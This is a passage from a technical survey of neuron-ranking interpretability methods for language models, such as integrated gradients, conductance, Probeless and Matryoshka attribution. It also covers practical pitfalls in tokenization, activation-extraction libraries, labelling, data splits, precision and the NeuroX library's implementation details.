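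$$R(n) = \underset{\ell}{\text{mean}}\,\left|(z_n - z'_n)\,\frac{\partial M_{-\ell}}{\partial z_n}\right|$$

Here $M_{-\ell}$ marks the gradient with layer $\ell$ blocked. Suppose a neuron in a 32-layer model has an estimated direct effect of +5 and an estimated effect of −5 through layer 20, but the true effect through layer 20 is −3. Attribution patching gives 0 instead of 2. Blocking layer 20 gives 5 and blocking any other layer gives 0, so the average is about 0.16. The neuron no longer scores 0, although it still ranks low. The absolute value also discards the sign, and a neuron whose effects truly cancel gets a positive score. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works at a different granularity.

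### When one neuron can stand in for another

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of ablating each neuron alone can miss neurons that matter. Let the output be $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ with both neurons at 1. The sum is 2 and the output stops rising at 1, so the gradient is zero and gradient times activation gives both neurons a score of 0. Ablating either neuron alone leaves a sum of 1 and an unchanged output, but ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

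Integrated gradients, or IG, averages the gradient along the straight path from the reference $x'$ to the actual values $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both neurons increase together from zero. The gradient is 1 until each reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each neuron scores 0.5. The scores add up to the joint effect of 1, a property called completeness.

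A second function, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, rises above zero only when both neurons are active.

| Calculation, both neurons at 1 | Either neuron suffices: $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ | Both neurons needed: $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the actual values × activation | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient at the zero reference × activation | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Ablating one neuron | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
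| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Ablating both neurons | 1 | 1 |

Each entry correctly describes the effect of a different change to the model. The gradient at the actual values gives the effect of small changes to the model as it stands, and the gradient at zero gives the effect of small changes when both neurons are off. Single ablation measures the effect of losing one neuron while the other still works. Joint ablation measures the effect of losing both, but not the effect of either one alone.

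The 0.5 from integrated gradients is a neuron's share of the joint effect, not the effect of any single intervention. Here it equals the average effect of removing the neuron over the two possible orders of removal. It is the same whether the neurons are interchangeable or both necessary. Arora, Acharya and colleagues cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how local changes affect a model, though it may do better in particular cases.

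Adding a weaker neuron to the first function also changes the ranking. With output $\min(1, x_1+x_2) + 0.3x_3$ and all three neurons at 1, single ablation ranks $x_3$ first, since only $x_3$ has a nonzero score. Integrated gradients ranks it last, with a score of 0.3 against 0.5 for each of the others. To preserve the output with as few neurons as possible, one would keep $x_1$, then $x_3$, and add $x_2$ last, because $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is kept.

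### Conductance and knowledge neurons

Integrated gradients was designed for a network's inputs, whose values a researcher can move directly. Neurons inside the network change as a result of the inputs, and researchers have adapted the method to them in several ways. Arora and colleagues call conductance the most principled version. It moves the inputs from reference to actual in $m$ steps and credits the neuron, at each step, with the gradient times the change in its activation:

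$$\text{Cond}(n) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(z_n^{(i)} - z_n^{(i-1)}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_n}\bigg|_{i}$$

A common variant, IG-inputs, averages the gradients first and multiplies by the total change:

$$\text{IG}_{\text{inputs}}(n) \approx (z_n - z'_n)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_n}\bigg|_{i}$$

Conductance and IG-inputs agree if the neuron's activation changes at a steady rate along the path, but can differ otherwise. For example, if the output is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and $x_2$ in the second, conductance gives all the credit to $x_1$ because the output has already reached its limit when $x_2$ starts to rise. IG-inputs gives 0.5 to each. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that the two methods strongly agree in practice, but they tested attention heads and whole MLP blocks, where activations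 may change more evenly than in single neurons.

Dai and colleagues introduced another version in 2022 to find "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons in BERT that help the model recall a given fact. Their score scales one neuron's own activation up from zero and integrates the gradient of the correct answer's probability $P$:

$$K(n) = z_n\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha z_n)}{\partial z_n}\,d\alpha = P(z_n) - P(0)$$

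The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. If only neuron $n$ is scaled, the knowledge-neuron score equals the effect of ablating it to zero, so it gives 0 and 0 in the saturation example. Computing the score separately for each neuron is slower than ablation because each neuron needs several gradient evaluations instead of one forward pass. Scaling many neurons at once saves time, but the scores are then computed along a joint path, like the one that gave 0.5 and 0.5.

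This probably explains why compute requirements differ so much. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients on Llama-3.1-8B takes about 25 GPU-days per task, because they run it separately for each attention head. Arora and colleagues ran a version on the same model's MLP neurons with 10 backward passes. Their formula varies a single neuron, but 10 passes are far too few to treat each neuron separately, so their code presumably varies many at once.

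The term "conductance" has two meanings. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it using a path along the neuron's own activation, while Arora and colleagues define it using a path along the inputs.

### Choices that change the ranking

Three studies, two using gradient times activation and one using attribution patching, show how much a method's name leaves unspecified. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons that help answer questions about everyday life in 16 countries. Onami and colleagues looked for neurons behind legal reasoning, using mathematics, medicine and other tasks for comparison. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared the neurons behind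 46 language and reasoning tasks.

| Choice | Yamamoto and colleagues | Onami and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quantity | Probability of the answer | Probability of the answer | Logit difference between two answers |
| Reference | Zero | Zero | Activation on an alternative prompt |
| Combining prompts | Sum weighted by the answer's probability | Mean | Sum |
| Neurons selected | Top 1% in MLPs, 0.2% in attention | Top 0.5% | Top 0.1% |

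The ranking of neurons can depend on which output quantity a researcher measures. A neuron that raises the logits of "published" and "publishes" equally has no effect on their logit difference, but it can still raise the probability of "published" by lowering the probability of other words. Probability and log-probability give the same ranking on a single prompt, because their gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every neuron. That factor varies between prompts, so the rankings can differ when a researcher averages over prompts.

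Yamamoto and colleagues weight each prompt by the probability $P$ of the correct answer, arguing that confident predictions carry more reliable information. But the gradient of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. With two possible answers, it is $P(1-P)$ times the gradient of the logit difference, so a prompt's total weight is $P^2(1-P)$. This weight peaks at a probability of two thirds and is 15 times smaller at 99%, so very confident predictions count for less than moderately confident ones, which is the opposite of what Yamamoto and colleagues intended.

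A neuron's rank depends on the reference activation it is compared with. Han and colleagues take the reference from a paired prompt, such as "86 + 16" for "86 + 15". A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores exactly zero, even if the model could not do addition without it. If the reference activation is zero instead, that neuron can rank near the top, along with neurons that handle the answer format.

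Yamamoto and colleagues, who use zero, remove such neurons in two other ways. They subtract each neuron's score on prompts that contain only the answer choices and instructions, and they exclude the top 1% of neurons on a reading task about country names. Suppressing the remaining neurons lowered performance on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but barely changed performance on general language benchmarks.

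Onami and colleagues did not initially exclude neurons shared across tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons were the same in all seven tasks. For the two Qwen3 models, suppressing the neurons selected for one task reduced accuracy on nearly every task to almost zero. The suppressed neurons became task-specific only after the researchers excluded the shared ones.

They also report that suppressing random neurons, as a control, leaves performance almost unchanged, but doing so raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a Chinese legal benchmark from 25% to 46%. Accuracy on that benchmark therefore probably depends on things other than legal reasoning, such as whether the model gives its answer in the expected form.

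A neuron's rank can depend on how its token scores are reduced to one number. For example, on a four-token prompt, neuron A might score 8, 0, 0, 0; neuron B 3, 3, 3, 3; and neuron C 0, 0, 0, 5. The maximum over tokens ranks A highest, the mean ranks B highest, and the final token's score ranks C highest. Yamamoto and colleagues take the maximum because cultural content need not appear in every token, whereas Han and colleagues use the final token. If the later test suppresses a neuron on all tokens, the matching linear estimate is the sum over tokens, which ranks neurons in the same order as the mean.

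**Sign and averaging.** A neuron that lowers the correct answer's probability has a negative score, so a signed ranking puts it at the bottom, while a ranking by absolute value may put it at the top. If a neuron scores +5 on half of the prompts and −5 on the other half, its average score is zero. Taking absolute values before averaging, rather than after, gives 5. Rankings for single prompts can still place such neurons high, but they also reflect whatever else is particular to those prompts.

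A neuron's score can depend on which quantity is scored. In a gated MLP like Llama's, a neuron's activation is $\text{SiLU}(g) \times u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two weighted sums of the token's vector and $\text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$, with $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Yamamoto and colleagues score $g$. Exact ablation would give $g$ and the full activation the same score, because setting $g$ to zero also sets the activation to zero. With gradient times activation, however, the score for $g$ is the score for the full activation multiplied by $1 + g(1-\sigma(g))$. This factor is about −0.76 at $g = -2$, so the same neuron on the same prompt can seem to support the answer under one definition and oppose it under the other.

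Onami and colleagues select 5,570 neurons, the top 0.5%, which implies a total of about 1.11 million. That is more than twice the number of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Counting $g$ and $u$ as separate neurons and adding the entries of the attention queries, keys and values gives this total, so one MLP neuron can take two places in the top 0.5%. The same counting method reproduces their figure for Qwen3-8B.

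### Modified gradients and learned rankings

Two newer approaches try to overcome the limits of a plain gradient. RelP (relevance patching) changes only the backward pass. It treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the $\sigma(g)$ in SiLU as constants, and halves the gradient where two computed values are multiplied. By the same idea, $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ is treated as the sum times a constant of ½. Each neuron then scores 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients, after a single backward pass.

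Arora and colleagues compared the two methods on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. About 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP were nearly enough to reproduce the model's behaviour when the researchers replaced all other neurons with their average activations. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. The choice of unit mattered even more, since with integrated gradients, sets of MLP neurons could be about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output dimensions.

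Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues start every neuron at a score of zero. At each training step they draw a random budget $k$ and a pair of prompts, and give each neuron a weight $\alpha_n = \sigma(S_n + c_k)$, where $S_n$ is its score and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. Each neuron's activation becomes a mixture:

$$\alpha_n \times \text{own activation} + (1-\alpha_n) \times \text{counterfactual activation}$$

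Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Since $k$ varies from step to step, the scores have to work for both small and large sets, which produces one ordering of all neurons.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are, apart from a small error, a weighted form of integrated gradients with the average subtracted. Later steps differ because the mixture then depends on the scores learned so far. In the three-neuron example, training could in principle produce the order $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ start with equal scores and receive identical updates, so they would stay tied. Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but the scores of near-copies may separate slowly.

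Matryoshka attribution, which learns its ranking, leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. That benchmark scores attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them, so tests on single MLP neurons are more relevant here. Arora, Acharya and colleagues ran such tests in Llama-3.1-8B, giving the method the same compute as the main gradient methods. They kept the top-ranked neurons and replaced the activations of the rest with counterfactual ones. Matryoshka attribution recovered the most logit difference, averaged over set sizes. A second measure gives more weight to small sets and counts only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. On this measure, the method beat integrated gradients for some types of unit and came close behind for others. Sampling small sets more often during training put it ahead on the second measure but somewhat lowered its score on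 the first.

Part of this lead comes from training Matryoshka attribution on almost exactly the operation that the test performs, which none of the gradient methods do. The method is therefore a good choice for finding a small set of neurons that preserves a behaviour, but its lead is weaker evidence that its top-ranked neuron has the largest individual effect. The neuron-level baselines include a close relative of RelP but not RelP itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether Matryoshka attribution or RelP ranks single neurons better.

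## Preparing the same activations and labels for every method

Before comparing methods, a researcher builds a table of activations with one row per word, one column per neuron and a column for the concept label. The values depend on how the software splits words, where in the model it reads activations and how it rounds numbers. Two methods with the same formula can rank neurons differently if they start from different tables.

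### From word pieces to words

Labels describe whole words, but many tokens are only parts of words. Dalvi and colleagues show how two tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, handle "Mauritians". BERT's tokenizer produces "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s", while GPT-2's produces "M", "aur", "it" and "ians". (The lower-case "ma" is odd, because they name the version of BERT that keeps capital letters. The example may come from the uncased version, which has a different vocabulary.)

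Each neuron therefore has four activations on this word, for example 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.4. The researcher has to reduce them to one value.

| Rule | Value for the word | Active at a threshold of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | 0.2 | No |
| Last piece | 2.4 | Yes |
| Mean | 0.75 | No |

The NeuroX library offers all three rules. With a threshold of 1, the IoU method counts "Mauritians" as activating the neuron only under the last-piece rule.

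For GPT-2, the last piece is the safest choice. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations on "M" are the same for every word that starts with that piece in the same context. BERT processes text in both directions, so its activations on the first piece can carry information about the whole word.

Averaging works for both models but dilutes short peaks. A neuron that reaches 2.4 on a one-piece word keeps the full value, while the same peak on a four-piece word shrinks to 0.75. Rare words such as foreign names tend to have more pieces, so averaging puts neurons for names at a disadvantage. Averaging also tends to narrow the spread of activations on split words. Because the Gaussian probe uses a separate variance for each class, it could then partly tell names from common words by their number of pieces.

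Matching pieces to words is error-prone too. In a French example from Dalvi and colleagues, FlauBERT's tokenizer splits "qu'" into two pieces when another word follows but keeps it whole at the end of the text, so a script that tokenizes words one at a time can miscount the pieces. BERT also puts a special marker before the first word, and a script that ignores it pairs every label with the activations of the preceding token. This mistake can go unnoticed because each vector also reflects neighbouring words, so the probe may still beat chance.

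The safest approach is to save each word piece's activations with the index of its word. The researcher can then change the rule for combining pieces into words without running the model again.

### Reading activations from the model

Most open-weight language models run on code from Hugging Face's transformers library. A researcher can read a model's activations either by reimplementing the model with built-in access points or by wrapping the original code and intercepting values as it runs.

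TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, took the first approach until version 2. Dumas (2025) objects in *nnterp* that such reimplementations introduce a numerical mismatch with the original models, though he does not give its size. His objection no longer applies to the library's recommended way of loading models. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the April 2026 release keeps the Hugging Face model and adds a thin adapter for each architecture. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, and a test suite compares each adapter's outputs with those of the original. The old loading function still works, but the next major version will remove it.

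The upgrade also changes some activations on purpose. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the old loader rewrote a model's weights by default, and the new one leaves them unchanged unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. One of the old steps, centring, subtracts the average of each token's vector from every entry. This does not affect GPT-2's predictions, because the normalisation before each later step subtracts that average anyway.

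Centring can still change a ranking of output dimensions, because it subtracts the average difference of means over all dimensions from each dimension's own difference. If two dimensions have differences of 3 and −2.5 and the average is 0.5, centring turns them into 2.5 and −3. Probeless with absolute values then ranks the second dimension first. The activations of MLP neurons stay the same, apart from rounding, because these neurons receive their input after the normalisation. The old loader also centred the logits, which leaves logit differences and probabilities unchanged but changes attribution scores for a single raw logit.

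NNsight takes the second approach and wraps the original code. It was developed by NDIF, a project at Northeastern University that also runs large models remotely for researchers. According to NDIF, the package has reached release 0.8.4. Because NNsight exposes Hugging Face's code as it is, users have to handle differences between models. In NDIF's *nnsight* examples, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple whose first item holds the activations, while a Llama layer returns the activations directly.

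Llama layers used to return tuples as well. Dumas reports that Llama and Qwen layers switched to plain tensors (arrays of numbers) in transformers 4.54, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. The release notes, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list six breaking changes but not this one.

The bugs raised no errors because the same code is valid for both formats. With a tuple, `output[0]` contains the activations of all prompts in a batch, but with a tensor it contains only those of the first prompt. Setting `output[0]` to zero on a tensor with a batch of eight prompts would therefore ablate only one of them, and the average effect would look far too small. Similarly, `output[0][:, -1]` used to return all 4,096 activations on the last token of each prompt, but on a tensor it returns the activation of the last neuron on every token of the first prompt.

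nnterp, Dumas's own library, is a layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of every model the same names and always returns layer outputs as tensors. Each time it loads a model, it runs four checks:

1. The outputs of the model's parts have the expected shapes.
2. Attention probabilities add up to 1.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping layers does not let later tokens influence earlier ones.

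Dumas says these checks caught the 4.54 change on the day of its release. He calls them sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness, and warns that subtle bugs may remain. According to the nnterp documentation, a model that loads successfully is only "probably working correctly". The checks also don't cover every way of reading activations. For example, Dumas notes that NNsight's caching function still returns raw tuples.

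TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives two old names for the access point `attn.hook_out`. In version 2, one referred to the attention output, which is added to a token's vector, and the other referred to the vector after that addition. Both have 768 entries in GPT-2, so a shape check cannot distinguish them. To find out which one the code returns, a researcher can add the layer's input to the returned value. If the sum equals the input of the layer's second normalisation, the value is the attention output alone.

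MLP neurons need particular care because a library's access point may return something other than their activations. In nnterp, `mlps_output` returns the MLP's output. TransformerLens documents `mlp.hook_pre`, which holds one value per MLP neuron, but from before the nonlinearity. If a neuron's values there are −1 on concept tokens and −5 on other tokens, it seems to respond to the concept, but with a ReLU its activation is zero on all of them.

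| Library | Model code | Layer outputs | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | Reimplementation | Centred by default where the model allows it | Before or after the nonlinearity |
| TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face's | Original values by default | Documented before the nonlinearity |
| NNsight | Hugging Face's | Name and format depend on the model | Readable as the input of the second MLP matrix |
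| nnterp | Hugging Face's | Same name and format for every model | Only through NNsight |

Dumas lists direct access to MLP neurons and support for encoders like BERT as future work. For BERT, NeuroX can extract layer outputs, and a more general extractor lists the model's components so the user can choose among them.

Layer numbering also differs between tools. Entry 0 in Hugging Face's list of hidden states is the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, whereas layer 0 in NNsight is the first layer itself. Dalvi and colleagues label a BERT neuron for gerunds "Layer 0: 249", which could refer to the embeddings or to the first layer's output. For GPT-2 and Llama, the last entry in Hugging Face's list has the model's final normalisation applied, so it differs from the last layer's output.

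These differences make it worth running a few sentences through the plain Hugging Face model and comparing its activations with the library's at the exact point under study. The check needs repeating after upgrades. Transformers has since reached version 5.22.0, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### Labels and comparison words

Some text already has hand-made labels for properties such as part of speech. For other concepts, NeuroX can label words by looking them up in a list, matching them against a regular expression (a pattern of characters), or applying a Python function.

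Word lists, regular expressions and functions all label a word by its form alone. Dalvi and colleagues illustrate the regular expression with a pattern for words made only of digits. It would label "7.567" and "14.24" as non-numbers, although both are among the top words for neurons that the same paper associates with numbers. Their example function picks out words that end in "-ing", which include "king" and "during". A list would give "published" the same label in "the agency published the report", where it is a past-tense verb, and in "the published report", where it is a participle.

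Random labelling errors would have little effect on a Probeless ranking, because on average they shrink every neuron's difference of means by the same factor. Errors from a labelling rule are systematic, so they can change the ranking. For example, if a rule labels every word ending in "-ing" as a gerund, it mislabels "king" and "during", and neurons that detect the spelling can rank above neurons that detect gerunds.

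A method also needs negative examples, which are words without the concept. Fan and colleagues randomly draw as many negatives as there are positives. Their part-of-speech data contain 40,137 words with 20 tags, and 1,742 are past-tense verbs. If the negatives for this tag follow the proportions of the other 19 tags, 38% are nouns and fewer than 4% are present-tense verbs. Only about 65 of the 1,742 negatives would then test whether a neuron distinguishes past from present, so a search for tense neurons should use present-tense verbs as its negatives.

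The number of negatives also matters, at least for IoU. Suppose one neuron is active on 90% of past-tense verbs and 5% of other words, and a second is active on 60% of past-tense verbs and no other words. In a balanced sample, the first scores 0.86 and the second 0.60. In the full data, where past-tense verbs make up 4.3% of the words, the first neuron has more false alarms than hits, and its score drops to 0.43, below the second neuron's unchanged 0.60. Probeless scores would not change on average, since a difference of means does not depend on group size. The researcher should therefore draw the negatives once, save the list, and use it for every method.

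Attribution methods do not fit easily into this table. A probe for the past tense uses the neuron activations at "published". But GPT-2 and Llama predict that word while processing the token before it, such as "agency", so their activations at "published" cannot affect the prediction. The probe and the attribution method therefore use different rows, even for the same sentence. Training the probe on the activations at "agency", with the tense of the next word as the label, makes both methods use the same row. However, the probe then tests whether a neuron encodes the tense of the next word rather than the tense of the word just read.

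### Training and test data

Fan and colleagues use 70% of each concept's examples for training, 15% for choosing settings (the development set), and 15% for testing. They drop concepts with fewer than 200 examples to keep training stable.

This minimum is low for probes. The smallest remaining part-of-speech concept, plural proper nouns, has 204 examples. With as many negatives, that makes about 286 examples for training and 61 for testing. At 90% accuracy, 61 test examples give a margin of error of about ±7.5 percentage points. The small training set is a bigger problem, because a linear probe on 768 neurons without a regularization penalty can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 769 examples if their activation vectors are affinely independent. Four of the 20 part-of-speech concepts have fewer than 769 training examples.

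A larger training set does not help if the same words also appear in the test set. If "published" occurs in both, the probe can learn to recognise the word and answer correctly without any information about tense. This overlap is hard to avoid when each occurrence is assigned to a split at random. If a word occurs five times and one occurrence is in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set. Control tasks, which give each word a random label, measure how much a probe can memorise.

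Assigning all occurrences of a word to the same split prevents the overlap, but frequent words then make the splits uneven. In newspaper text, "said" may account for a large share of all past-tense verbs, so it helps to cap the number of examples per word. The approach is impossible for a concept that covers only one word. Fan and colleagues have 1,177 examples of the tag TO, all of them the word "to", so any neuron that detects this word will look like a perfect neuron for the concept.

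Methods that do not train a probe should use the same data split as the probes. If Probeless averaged over all the data, it would have 43% more examples than a probe, and its ranking would already reflect the test words. The development set also needs a rule, because LCA's penalty search and the Gaussian probe's greedy search use held-out data and Probeless does not. Most importantly, no method should use the test set before its ranking is final.

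### Storage and precision

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per activation, one million tokens need the following space.

| Activations | Values per token | Size at 16 bits | Size at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, layer outputs | 12 × 768 = 9,216 | 18 GB | 37 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer outputs | 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 | 262 GB | 524 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP neurons | 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 | 918 GB | 1,835 GB |

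NeuroX can save activations as text (JSON) or in a binary format (HDF5). Text is easier to inspect, but the BERT activations would take more than 90 GB at about ten characters per number.

Most comparisons need fewer than a million tokens. The model has to process whole sentences, but the researcher can save activations for only the words that the analysis uses. Saving the activations of all of Llama's MLP neurons for 1,742 past-tense verbs and as many negatives takes about 3.2 GB. Probeless needs even less storage because it only requires running totals for each neuron and class, which take up less than 4 MB. Saved activations are useful for training probes, which requires repeated passes over the data. Attribution methods also require running the model.

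A smaller sample affects some methods more than others. IoU with a threshold at the top 0.5% of activations would depend on 17 of the 3,484 words. Half of the 3,484 words are past-tense verbs, so the threshold would also differ from one set on ordinary text. It is better to calculate thresholds on a larger random sample and then apply them to the saved words.

Saving at 16 bits rounds each activation to about three significant digits. This hardly matters for most neurons, since rounding errors tend to cancel out in an average, but it can erase real differences in a neuron with a large constant offset. Between 512 and 1,024, the usual 16-bit format has steps of 0.5. If a neuron is at 1,000.0 on other words and 1,000.2 on past-tense verbs, both are saved as 1,000 and the difference is lost. Standardising the saved values cannot recover it, but subtracting each neuron's mean before saving preserves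 it. The bfloat16 format, common for running large models, has steps of 4 in the same range.

The calculations that follow need higher precision than the saved data. In the usual 16-bit format, a running total of ones stops growing at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds down to 2,048. Sums used to compute a mean should therefore use at least 32 bits.

Running the whole model at 16 bits is riskier than rounding its activations afterwards, because errors can build up from layer to layer. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs (the "experts"), are especially sensitive. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that a small error can lead such a model to select a different expert, and reports an error spread of about 0.002 in the logits of one such model, Mixtral, at half precision. Even when the output changes this little, a neuron in an expert that is no longer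 selected has no activation on that token.

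## Putting the methods behind a common interface

Two methods can use the same table of activations and labels differently. One script may standardise the activations while another leaves them raw, or one may number neurons within a layer and another across the whole model. A common interface replaces the separate scripts with one set of functions and data formats. The main example for neuron rankings is NeuroX, though its source code shows that functions with similar names can still differ substantially.

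### From a graphical tool to a library

NeuroX began as a program with a graphical interface. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to rank neurons. Only Linguistic Correlation Analysis, the elastic-net probe, uses a labelled concept. The second method uses properties such as the variance of a neuron's activations, and the third uses correlations between several models. Dalvi and colleagues (2023) say this version had one interpretation method, presumably because they count only methods that use a concept.

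The 2019 tool had access to the running model, so a user could ablate neurons in a translation model, or set them to chosen values, and see how the translation and the model's overall score changed.

The 2023 version is a Python library with three modules. The data module extracts activations and labels words, the interpretation module ranks neurons, and the analysis module evaluates and displays the rankings. According to Dalvi and colleagues, each ranking method implements at least three functions:

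- `train_probe` takes activations and labels and returns a probe. For a method without training, it only stores the data.
- `evaluate_probe` measures the probe's performance on another set of examples.
- `get_neuron_ordering` returns the neurons from most to least important.

With this design, switching methods would require changing only the name of the method. The documented code is less uniform.

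### Running two methods on the same activations

The following code ranks neurons for past-tense verbs, which have the tag VBD, first with the elastic-net probe and then with Probeless.

```python
X, y, maps = utils.create_tensors(
    tokens, activations, "OTHER",
    binarized_tag="VBD", balance_data=True)

probe = linear_probe.train_logistic_regression_probe(
    X, y, lambda_l1=0.01, lambda_l2=0.01)
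order_lca, cutoffs = linear_probe.get_neuron_ordering(probe, maps[0])

order_probeless = probeless.get_neuron_ordering(X, y)
```

`create_tensors` puts the activations in `X`, with one row per word, and the labels in `y`. It treats every word without the target tag as a negative example, so a researcher who wants to compare past with present tense has to remove all other words beforehand. It then randomly drops negatives until both classes are the same size.

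Both methods have a function called `get_neuron_ordering`, but the elastic-net version takes a trained probe and the Probeless version takes the data. Probeless has no training or evaluation function. In the table, the three middle columns come from Dalvi and colleagues and the last from NeuroX's API reference. "Whole layers" means the method can also measure how well an entire layer predicts the concept.

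| Method | Needs training | Several classes | Whole layers | Arguments of `get_neuron_ordering` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probe, class names |
| Gaussian probe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probe, number of neurons to return |
| Probeless | No | Yes | No | Activations, labels |
| IoU | No | No | No | Activations, labels, threshold |
| MeanSelect | No | Yes | No | No documented module |

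None of these functions returns scores. A user sees that neuron 12 ranks above neuron 340, but not whether the two nearly tied.

Methods that are passed the same `X` can still end up using different numbers. NeuroX's IoU function sets every activation between −0.05 and 0.05 to zero in the caller's own array, so any method that runs afterwards receives the altered data. A neuron with an activation of 0.04 on past-tense verbs and −0.04 on all other words separates the two classes perfectly before the IoU call, but is zero on every word after it. If the activations are standardised and roughly bell-shaped, the call sets about 4% of them to zero. Giving each method its own copy of the array prevents this.

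Random steps can also give the methods different inputs. `create_tensors` has no seed argument, so calling it once per method can give each method different negatives. The same applies to `extract_independent_neurons`, which groups correlated neurons and keeps one random member of each group. Dalvi and colleagues recommend it as a first step to narrow the search. If it runs separately for each method, one method's input may lack neuron 12 and another's may lack its near-copy, neuron 340.

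### Decisions hidden in the defaults

NeuroX's linear probe sets both elastic-net penalties to zero by default, which makes it plain logistic regression. Users who want the value of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues use have to set it themselves. NeuroX also averages the prediction loss over the tokens in a batch, while the loss printed in Fan and colleagues' paper is a sum, so the same 0.01 penalizes the weights much more strongly in NeuroX.

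NeuroX's L2 penalty also differs from the usual one. It penalises the length of the weight vector, $\lVert\theta\rVert_2$, instead of the squared length. A note in the code says that this makes no difference because the penalty's strength can compensate. That is right for a search over many strengths, but not for a fixed one. The two penalties pull on a weight with these slopes:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta(n)}\,\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2 = \frac{\lambda\,\theta(n)}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta(n)}\,\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 = 2\lambda\,\theta(n)$$

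At the same $\lambda$, the squared penalty's slope is $2\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ times that of NeuroX's penalty. If the weight vector has length 10, the squared penalty is 20 times as steep.

The default of 10 epochs can be too short for a concept with few training examples. Plural proper nouns have 286, so training for 10 epochs in batches of 32 gives 90 steps. At the default learning rate, each step typically changes a weight by no more than about 0.001, so the total change is at most around 0.09. PyTorch initializes the weights for 768 neurons randomly between −0.036 and 0.036. Without a penalty to shrink them, these initial values can account for much of the final weight of a neuron that is only weakly related to the concept. The training function also has no seed argument, so the neuron ranking can change from run to run.

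To merge the classes of a multi-class probe, NeuroX follows Durrani and colleagues' percentage rule, raising the share of each class's total weight in steps of 1%. Antverg and Belinkov observed an equal number of neurons per class, which the NeuroX code does not enforce, so they may have used different code.

Neurons that enter at the same step are ordered arbitrarily. In the extreme case where all 14,336 MLP neurons of a Llama layer have the same weight, each step adds about 143 of them, so a top-100 set is an almost arbitrary selection from the first step. A higher `search_stride` makes the steps smaller.

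NeuroX's Probeless code scores a neuron for a tag by adding up the absolute differences between its mean on that tag and its mean on each other tag, so a rare tag counts as much as a common one. The earlier neuron T has means of −5 on past tense, 5 on present tense and 0 on other words, while V has means of 5, 5 and 0. With these three groups as tags, T scores 10 + 5 = 15 for past tense and V scores 0 + 5 = 5. The formula that Fan and colleagues print reverses the order, giving −5.5 for T and 4.5 for V. Since Fan implemented several of the library's methods, the missing absolute value may be an error only in the printed formula.

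The function named after IoU computes average precision instead. It sorts the words by activation, calculates the share of concept words among all words up to and including each concept word, and averages these shares. The two scores can give different results. In the table, C marks a concept word and O marks any other word. IoU uses each neuron's top four activations.

| Words from highest to lowest activation | IoU | Average precision |
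|---|---|---|
| C C O O O C C O | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| O C C C C O O O | 0.60 | 0.68 |

IoU ranks the second neuron above the first, and average precision reverses that order. Average precision also uses the sign of the activation, so a neuron whose activation is negative on past-tense verbs ranks near the bottom. The linear probe and Probeless discard the sign and can rank the same neuron near the top.

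**The Gaussian probe's constants.** NeuroX's Gaussian probe selects neurons by their performance on the training data, whereas the original method uses held-out data. Its prior also shrinks the variance it estimates for each neuron. If a class has $N$ training words and the table has $d$ neurons, the code multiplies the measured variance by

$$\frac{N}{N + 2d + 4}$$

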